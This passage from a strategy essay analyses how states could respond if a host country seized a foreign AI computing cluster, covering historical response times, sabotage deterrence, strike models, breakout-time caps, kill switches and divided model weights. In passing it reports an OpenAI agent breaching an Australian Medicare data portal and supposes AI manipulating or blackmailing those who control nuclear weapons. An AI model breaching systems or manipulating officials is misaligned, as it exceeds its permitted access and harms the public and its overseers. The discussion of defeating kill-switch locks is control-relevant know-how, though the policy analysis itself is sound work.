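The comparison has limits. The United States was demobilising and did not build weapons as fast as it could, so a determined actor that seized facilities in a crisis could move faster. Aircraft had to carry each bomb past Soviet defences, whereas AI might improve many weapons at once, and its software could be copied in minutes. Pimpale thinks the United States briefly had the ability to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s. If he is right, that ability came years after the first bomb, and the United States never used it to impose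 its will on the world.

### Reasoning without a test

No state has tried to disarm a nuclear power, so both sides rely on partial comparisons. The Gulf War shows what a technological lead can do against an army without nuclear weapons. North Korea shows how a state with a small nuclear arsenal can resist a far richer opponent, though one without superintelligence. The American nuclear monopoly is the best evidence that a new weapon can take years to become a usable force, though it is a single case in unusual circumstances.

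Strategic arguments are most reliable when they are based on physical work that an attacker can't avoid. If a plan needs 100,000 interceptors in orbit, we can use factory and rocket capacity to estimate how long it would take to build and launch them. A seizer's rivals would probably see much of that work and could respond before it was finished. AI might shorten each stage, but a two-week head start in computing wouldn't by itself put the seizer two weeks ahead in every factory.

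The argument is much weaker against capabilities that nobody has yet imagined. Fearon complains that no policy can be safe if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow. He is right that this makes discussion difficult, but such capabilities remain possible. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. Weisiger thinks that no message, however clever, would reliably persuade soldiers and leaders to act against their core interests. That seems likely for a whole chain of command, but less certain for a few people in important positions. Manipulating those few people, or exploiting an unforeseen flaw in a command network, would not require building factories, so there is no basis for setting a minimum time.

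## How quickly other states could respond

Nobody can say how little time a seizer's fastest options would take, so the safeguard depends on how quickly other states can detect a seizure, decide what to do and act. A government could probably take control of clusters on its own soil within a day of deciding to. Governments that used force against a facility abroad have often taken months or years to decide, though a state already at war hit foreign data centres within a day.

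### Detecting open and quiet seizures

If a host sends troops into a data centre and expels the foreign staff, the owner will know within minutes. Scher and colleagues note that sites with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide, so other governments will know where to look. It may still take a day or so to establish what happened. When drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the company at first spoke only of falling "objects". It did not mention drone strikes until more than a day after the attack, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

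A host could also take over quietly. If a local company owns the chips and employs most of the technicians, it could leave the foreign staff in place and assign a growing share of the chips to state work. Satellites can photograph a site's cooling equipment and measure its heat, but a busy chip gives off about the same heat whoever is using it. The foreign tenant would notice a cut in its own capacity but might not notice the host using idle or newly installed chips.

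Inspectors at a computing cluster would have a harder job than inspectors at a nuclear plant. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. One risk is that states stop trusting the monitoring of chips. Ideally, monitors could tell training from inference without seeing everything else. If states didn't trust that monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of running them. Telling training from inference also wouldn't reveal the misuse of an existing model, because answering a general's questions and answering a customer's are both inference.

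Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI advances with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive samples on paper filters in the days and weeks afterwards. An AI system that passes an important threshold leaves no such trace, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with cheap models surprised many observers of the field.

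An incident in Australia suggests how long a foreign government can remain unaware of something a company's AI has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The delay includes any time OpenAI took to discover the breach as well as to report it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. A company that had lost a whole cluster would have every reason to tell its government immediately, but one that merely suspected its host of misusing some chips might hesitate, especially if it had invested billions of dollars there.

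### How long governments have taken to decide

Egypt seized the Suez Canal openly. On July 26, 1956, President Nasser announced in a speech that Egypt was nationalising the canal company, whose shareholders were mostly British and French, and Egyptian officials took over its offices that evening. Israel invaded Egypt 95 days later under a secret agreement with Britain and France, whose troops landed a week after that. Britain and France had spent the intervening months assembling an invasion force, attending conferences and looking for a justification. American pressure soon forced them to stop, and Egypt kept the canal.

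Egypt had also kept ships moving through the canal after most of the foreign pilots who guided them left in mid-September. It used its own pilots and new recruits, though many people in London and Paris had expected traffic to collapse. Guiding ships is easier to learn than running a frontier AI cluster, but Egypt's success is a reason not to assume that a host will be helpless without the owner's experts.

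Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, on March 4, 2022. IAEA inspectors first reached it on September 1, almost six months later, and Ukraine had not recovered it by the end of 2025. The case is weak evidence about how long states would tolerate the seizure of an AI cluster, because Russia already had thousands of nuclear weapons and gained little military capability from the plant. Any attempt to destroy the plant could also have spread radioactive material across Ukraine, a risk that destroying a computing centre would not carry.

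Inspectors found Iran exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019, but Israel did not begin its large attack on the nuclear programme until June 13, 2025. The United States joined nine days later with bombs that Israel lacked, heavy enough to threaten the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. The American aircraft reached Iran less than a day after leaving Missouri, so nearly all of the six years went into diplomacy, sanctions, covert action and deciding whether to attack.

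Governments can be much quicker when they see a deadline. An American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962. President Kennedy learned of them two days later, announced a naval blockade on October 22 and began it on October 24. He wanted to act before the missiles were ready, and the US Navy was close by.

| Case | Trigger | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
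| Suez Canal | Nationalisation, July 26, 1956 | Israeli invasion, October 29; British and French landings, November 5 | 95 and 102 days |
| Cuba | Photographs of missile sites, October 14, 1962 | Naval blockade, October 24 | 10 days |
| Zaporizhzhia | Capture of the plant, March 4, 2022 | IAEA inspectors arrive, September 1; no recapture by the end of 2025 | 181 days; more than 3 years |
| Iran | Breach of the deal's limits, July 2019 | Israeli attack, June 13, 2025; American attack, June 22 | Almost 6 years |
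| Gulf data centres | American and Israeli attack on Iran, February 28, 2026 | Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites, March 1 | 1 day |

Five cases are too few to establish a typical response time, and only Suez and Zaporizhzhia began with the seizure of a facility. The list also leaves out most seizures that drew no military response. Governments nationalised hundreds of foreign businesses in the 1960s and 1970s, and these disputes usually led to lawsuits, sanctions and compensation rather than military action. The five cases do show that public knowledge of a seizure doesn't guarantee a quick response. They also suggest that governments act fastest when they have already decided what they won't tolerate and have forces in place, which is plausible but hard to confirm from so few examples.

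### Counter-seizure at home

The American order of June 12, 2026 shows how fast a government can act against a company subject to its laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that evening, and by midnight the company had disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the compliance window at roughly 90 minutes. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from other users.

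SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the company had launched both models days earlier, so the decision can't have taken long unless officials had been considering it before the launch. Officials also had a suitable legal tool in the "is informed" letter, which Lawfare explains imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. A government without such a tool might take days or weeks longer to act.

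Stopping the models took one evening, but agreeing on terms for restarting them took more than two weeks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes how the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 on June 26. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that global access was back by July 1. A counter-seizure would need the models running, so a dispute with the company could delay it by far more than 90 minutes.

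President Truman's seizure of most American steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, is a closer legal parallel. He ordered it hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies' managers kept running the mills, so the government didn't need thousands of steelmakers of its own. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. If a government took over AI clusters in the same way, 55 days could be more than enough to use them in a crisis, but a company that expected to win in court might cooperate reluctantly.

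Like the seizing state, a government that had gained legal control of a cluster would still have to move capacity from customers to state work and connect the models to its own systems. It could rely on domestic technicians, who would be more willing to help than foreign ones whose employer had just lost its property. It could also prepare contracts, security clearances and software beforehand without breaking any agreement.

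A state with no large cluster on its territory can't respond by seizing one. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report recommended placing nuclear plants in many countries for this reason, but most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States. A European or Asian state threatened by a seizure elsewhere might have to ask Washington for computing power, and the negotiation would delay its response.

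### Denial abroad

Iran's attack on Amazon shows that a state can quickly disable a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Drones struck two of Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged one in Bahrain. The attack damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be slow.

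*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more than six months after the March strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. The March strikes may not be the only cause. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports this only as Iran's claim.

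Iran was already at war and did not have to argue with allies about whether to attack. The sites were also ordinary cloud facilities, and neither their owner nor the host countries had expected to defend them as military assets. A state that had just seized a cluster would expect an attack and could move air defences there beforehand. It might also keep the foreign technicians inside to run the machines, and their presence would make other governments reluctant to bomb.

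Most of Amazon's customers resumed work by restoring backups in other regions. A host that seized a cluster could likewise restore a model's weights elsewhere if it had even a few chips there. Barnett thinks a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. A peace deal that returned the building would therefore leave the owner unsure whether the host still had the model. With a nuclear plant, the owner could at least measure how much material was missing.

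The table gives rough estimates of response times, based on these cases and on the tasks involved.

| Stage | Counter-seizure at home | Denial abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an open seizure | Minutes to a day | Minutes to a day |
| Detect quiet redirection | Days to months | Days to months |
| Decide | Hours to weeks | Days to months, or never |
| Carry out | Hours to take legal control; days to weeks to redirect the chips | Less than a day if forces are ready; weeks or months if not |

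Counter-seizure is easier to decide on because it attacks nobody and the government can reverse it. Denial does more to stop the seizer, but leaders have to accept the risk of war, and they may want more proof than the first day's reports contain.

### Deterring a seizure by threatening sabotage

States could decide faster by announcing in advance how they would respond. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme, by missile strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

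The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Here, the threat is instead to stop the project before it succeeds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarizes the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore attack the rival's computing or energy supply.

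Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that a lagging power would be desperate enough to bomb a rival's data centres. China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even without leading in AI. A government with these alternatives has less reason to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, so its threat to do so is less believable.

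*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion with a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it retaliates, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the up-front cost of acting. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth about 12. With a 10% chance, it must be worth 910, so even a very ambitious government would wait. In a race to AGI (AI that can do essentially all the work people do), the model has no equivalent of retaliation, because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. Waiting is then no longer safe and deterrence fails.

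That conclusion depends on the assumption of complete dominance, which is doubtful over a rival whose nuclear weapons survive. If Wildeford is right about those weapons, the formula for the nuclear standoff still applies and both sides have more time.

The threat of sabotage is better suited to a seizure than to a rival's own programme. A government may struggle to judge how close a foreign project is to superintelligence, but it would easily recognise a military occupation of a data centre. The former owner also knows the building's layout, power supply and software, which would help it plan sabotage. The host may be a small state without nuclear weapons, though it could have a nuclear-armed protector. However, a seized cluster may matter less than a rival's main programme, so a threat to start a war over it could seem exaggerated.

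### A model of strikes on computing sites

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. A quantitative model published in 2026 supports that warning for the United States and China.

The model estimates how long strikes would delay each country in reaching the amount of effective computing that might be needed for a superhuman AI researcher or for superintelligence. Effective computing counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. The model projects each country's chip supply and uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of software progress to calculate when the country would reach that amount, with and without the chips lost to strikes. The delay is the difference between the two dates. The modeller varied the share of computing destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, and whether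 the attacks continued.

| Scenario | Targets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90% of existing computing | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Minimal, supply chain | Chip and packaging factories | Peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak delay that shrinks more slowly if the attack comes later |
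| Maximal | An initial strike on 90%, then 90% of new computing every month | Much longer delay |

No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The modeller's rough overall estimate is a delay of one to five years. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and perhaps several buildings at each, on the territory of a nuclear power.

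The attacked country can recover much of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the leading company gets nine-tenths of them and uses them only for AI research, which nearly offsets the loss from a medium strike. After some attacks on factories alone, the company could end up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack.

Pooling the surviving chips can leave the leading company with more computing for research than it had before an attack, even if the attack destroys most of the country's chips. Suppose the company has a fifth of its country's chips (an invented share) and spends 37% of its computing on customers, which is the model's starting figure. It then uses about 13% of the country's computing for research. If an attack destroys 80% of all the chips and the government pools nine-tenths of the rest, the company has 18% of the original total. The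 attack would have to destroy about 86% of the chips before the company fell below its original 13%.

Pooling is similar to counter-seizure, since a government takes control of chips at home and directs them to one purpose. By the same calculation, a large AI power that lost one foreign cluster could increase its own research computing several times without building anything. Customers would lose service, and the calculation assumes that one company can use everyone's chips, which may differ in type and be spread across many sites.

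Strikes would work much better against a seizer than against the United States or China. The model's delays are short mainly because factories keep supplying new chips. A host under embargo would have no replacements, and its attackers would have one large target instead of dozens. If a strike left a tenth of the UAE cluster of December 2026 working, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 47 days instead of 5. The cluster could run about 5,100 copies instead of 51,000, which is still enough for a serious hacking campaign.

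The exact delays are unreliable because they depend on uncertain forecasts of chip supply and software progress. They also depend on the model's assumption that the attacked country spends whatever it takes to keep racing, but private investors might refuse to rebuild, which would lengthen the delay. The finding that replacement and pooling matter more than the size of the first strike is more reliable because it follows from how quickly countries are adding chips.

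### Capping AI to lengthen breakout time

A September 2026 proposal applies the logic of the 2015 Iran deal to a pause in AI development. It would set the limit by time instead of capability. States would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build gravely dangerous AI, such as a system that could improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks.

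The target breakout time is two to three years, long enough to be confident of at least one. Breakout time is hard to estimate because AI can speed up its own development, and an estimate of one year might turn out to mean four months. Limits on chips and limits on models can substitute for each other, so a country with a weaker model could keep more chips. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority would lower the limits to restore the breakout time.

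The interval may already be too short. The author thinks fully self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to eight months, and nobody can recall them. Even destroying every closed model would regain at most six to eight months at the current pace, for a total of about 18 to 32 months before fully self-improving AI. The rest of the time needed would have to come from tighter limits on chips.

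Barnett's objection about copies applies here too. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and inspectors could measure what remained, but a state that agreed to destroy a model could keep a copy on a few disks. If it then seized a cluster, its breakout time would be much shorter than the official one. A cap is therefore more reliable if states adopt it before anyone trains the model.

### Kill switches and divided weights

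Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests building the delay into the clusters. Nine founding countries would run a joint project, with half of its computing in the United States and the rest in other member countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Both measures are mainly meant to guard against an American takeover after the project has created AGI, but they would work against any host country.

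Cryptographers have a standard method for dividing a key this way. The key is one point on the curve of a polynomial of degree five, and each of the nine countries holds a different point. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so a host that added four stolen shares to its own would still learn nothing about the key.

This protects stored weights much better than weights in use. Once six countries have agreed to run a model, the chips have to work with decrypted weights, and a host that sends in troops at that moment may be able to copy them. Chips that keep the decrypted weights inside protected memory could make copying harder. Forethought proposes the division only "if technically feasible" and presents the plan as work in progress.

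A kill switch is meant to stop the machines before the host can use them. It would work in seconds, without bombs or casualties, but the host could cut the cables first. Designers could guard against this by making the chips stop unless they received new permission every few hours. The host would then have to defeat the lock, which might take its engineers a week or be practically impossible. Nobody has tested such a lock against a state with full physical control of the site.

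The rules for using the switch matter as much as the hardware. If any one founder could use it alone, the response would take only as long as the fastest government needed to decide. But any founder could also shut down the project by mistake or to extort concessions. If each of the nine had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 9%. Requiring six to agree would make this much less likely, but it would bring back the slow joint decision that the switch was supposed to avoid.

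Dividing the weights is meant to delay the host, as denaturing was for the consultants of 1946. Engineers could roughly estimate how long a host would need to separate denatured uranium. With well-encrypted weights, however, extra effort doesn't help, so the delay is almost unlimited unless the host finds a flaw or obtains the keys. The only remaining delay would then be the time it takes to start the model.

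The rule about small stocks is harder to apply to AI clusters, because a cluster has to hold every model it runs. Keeping unreleased weights at home would still leave the host with a released frontier model. A stricter rule would limit foreign sites to models no better than those a host could already download, but the owner would then give up much of the site's commercial value. The owner would also have to enforce the rule continuously, since it could send a stronger model there in minutes and might be tempted to whenever chips at home ran short.
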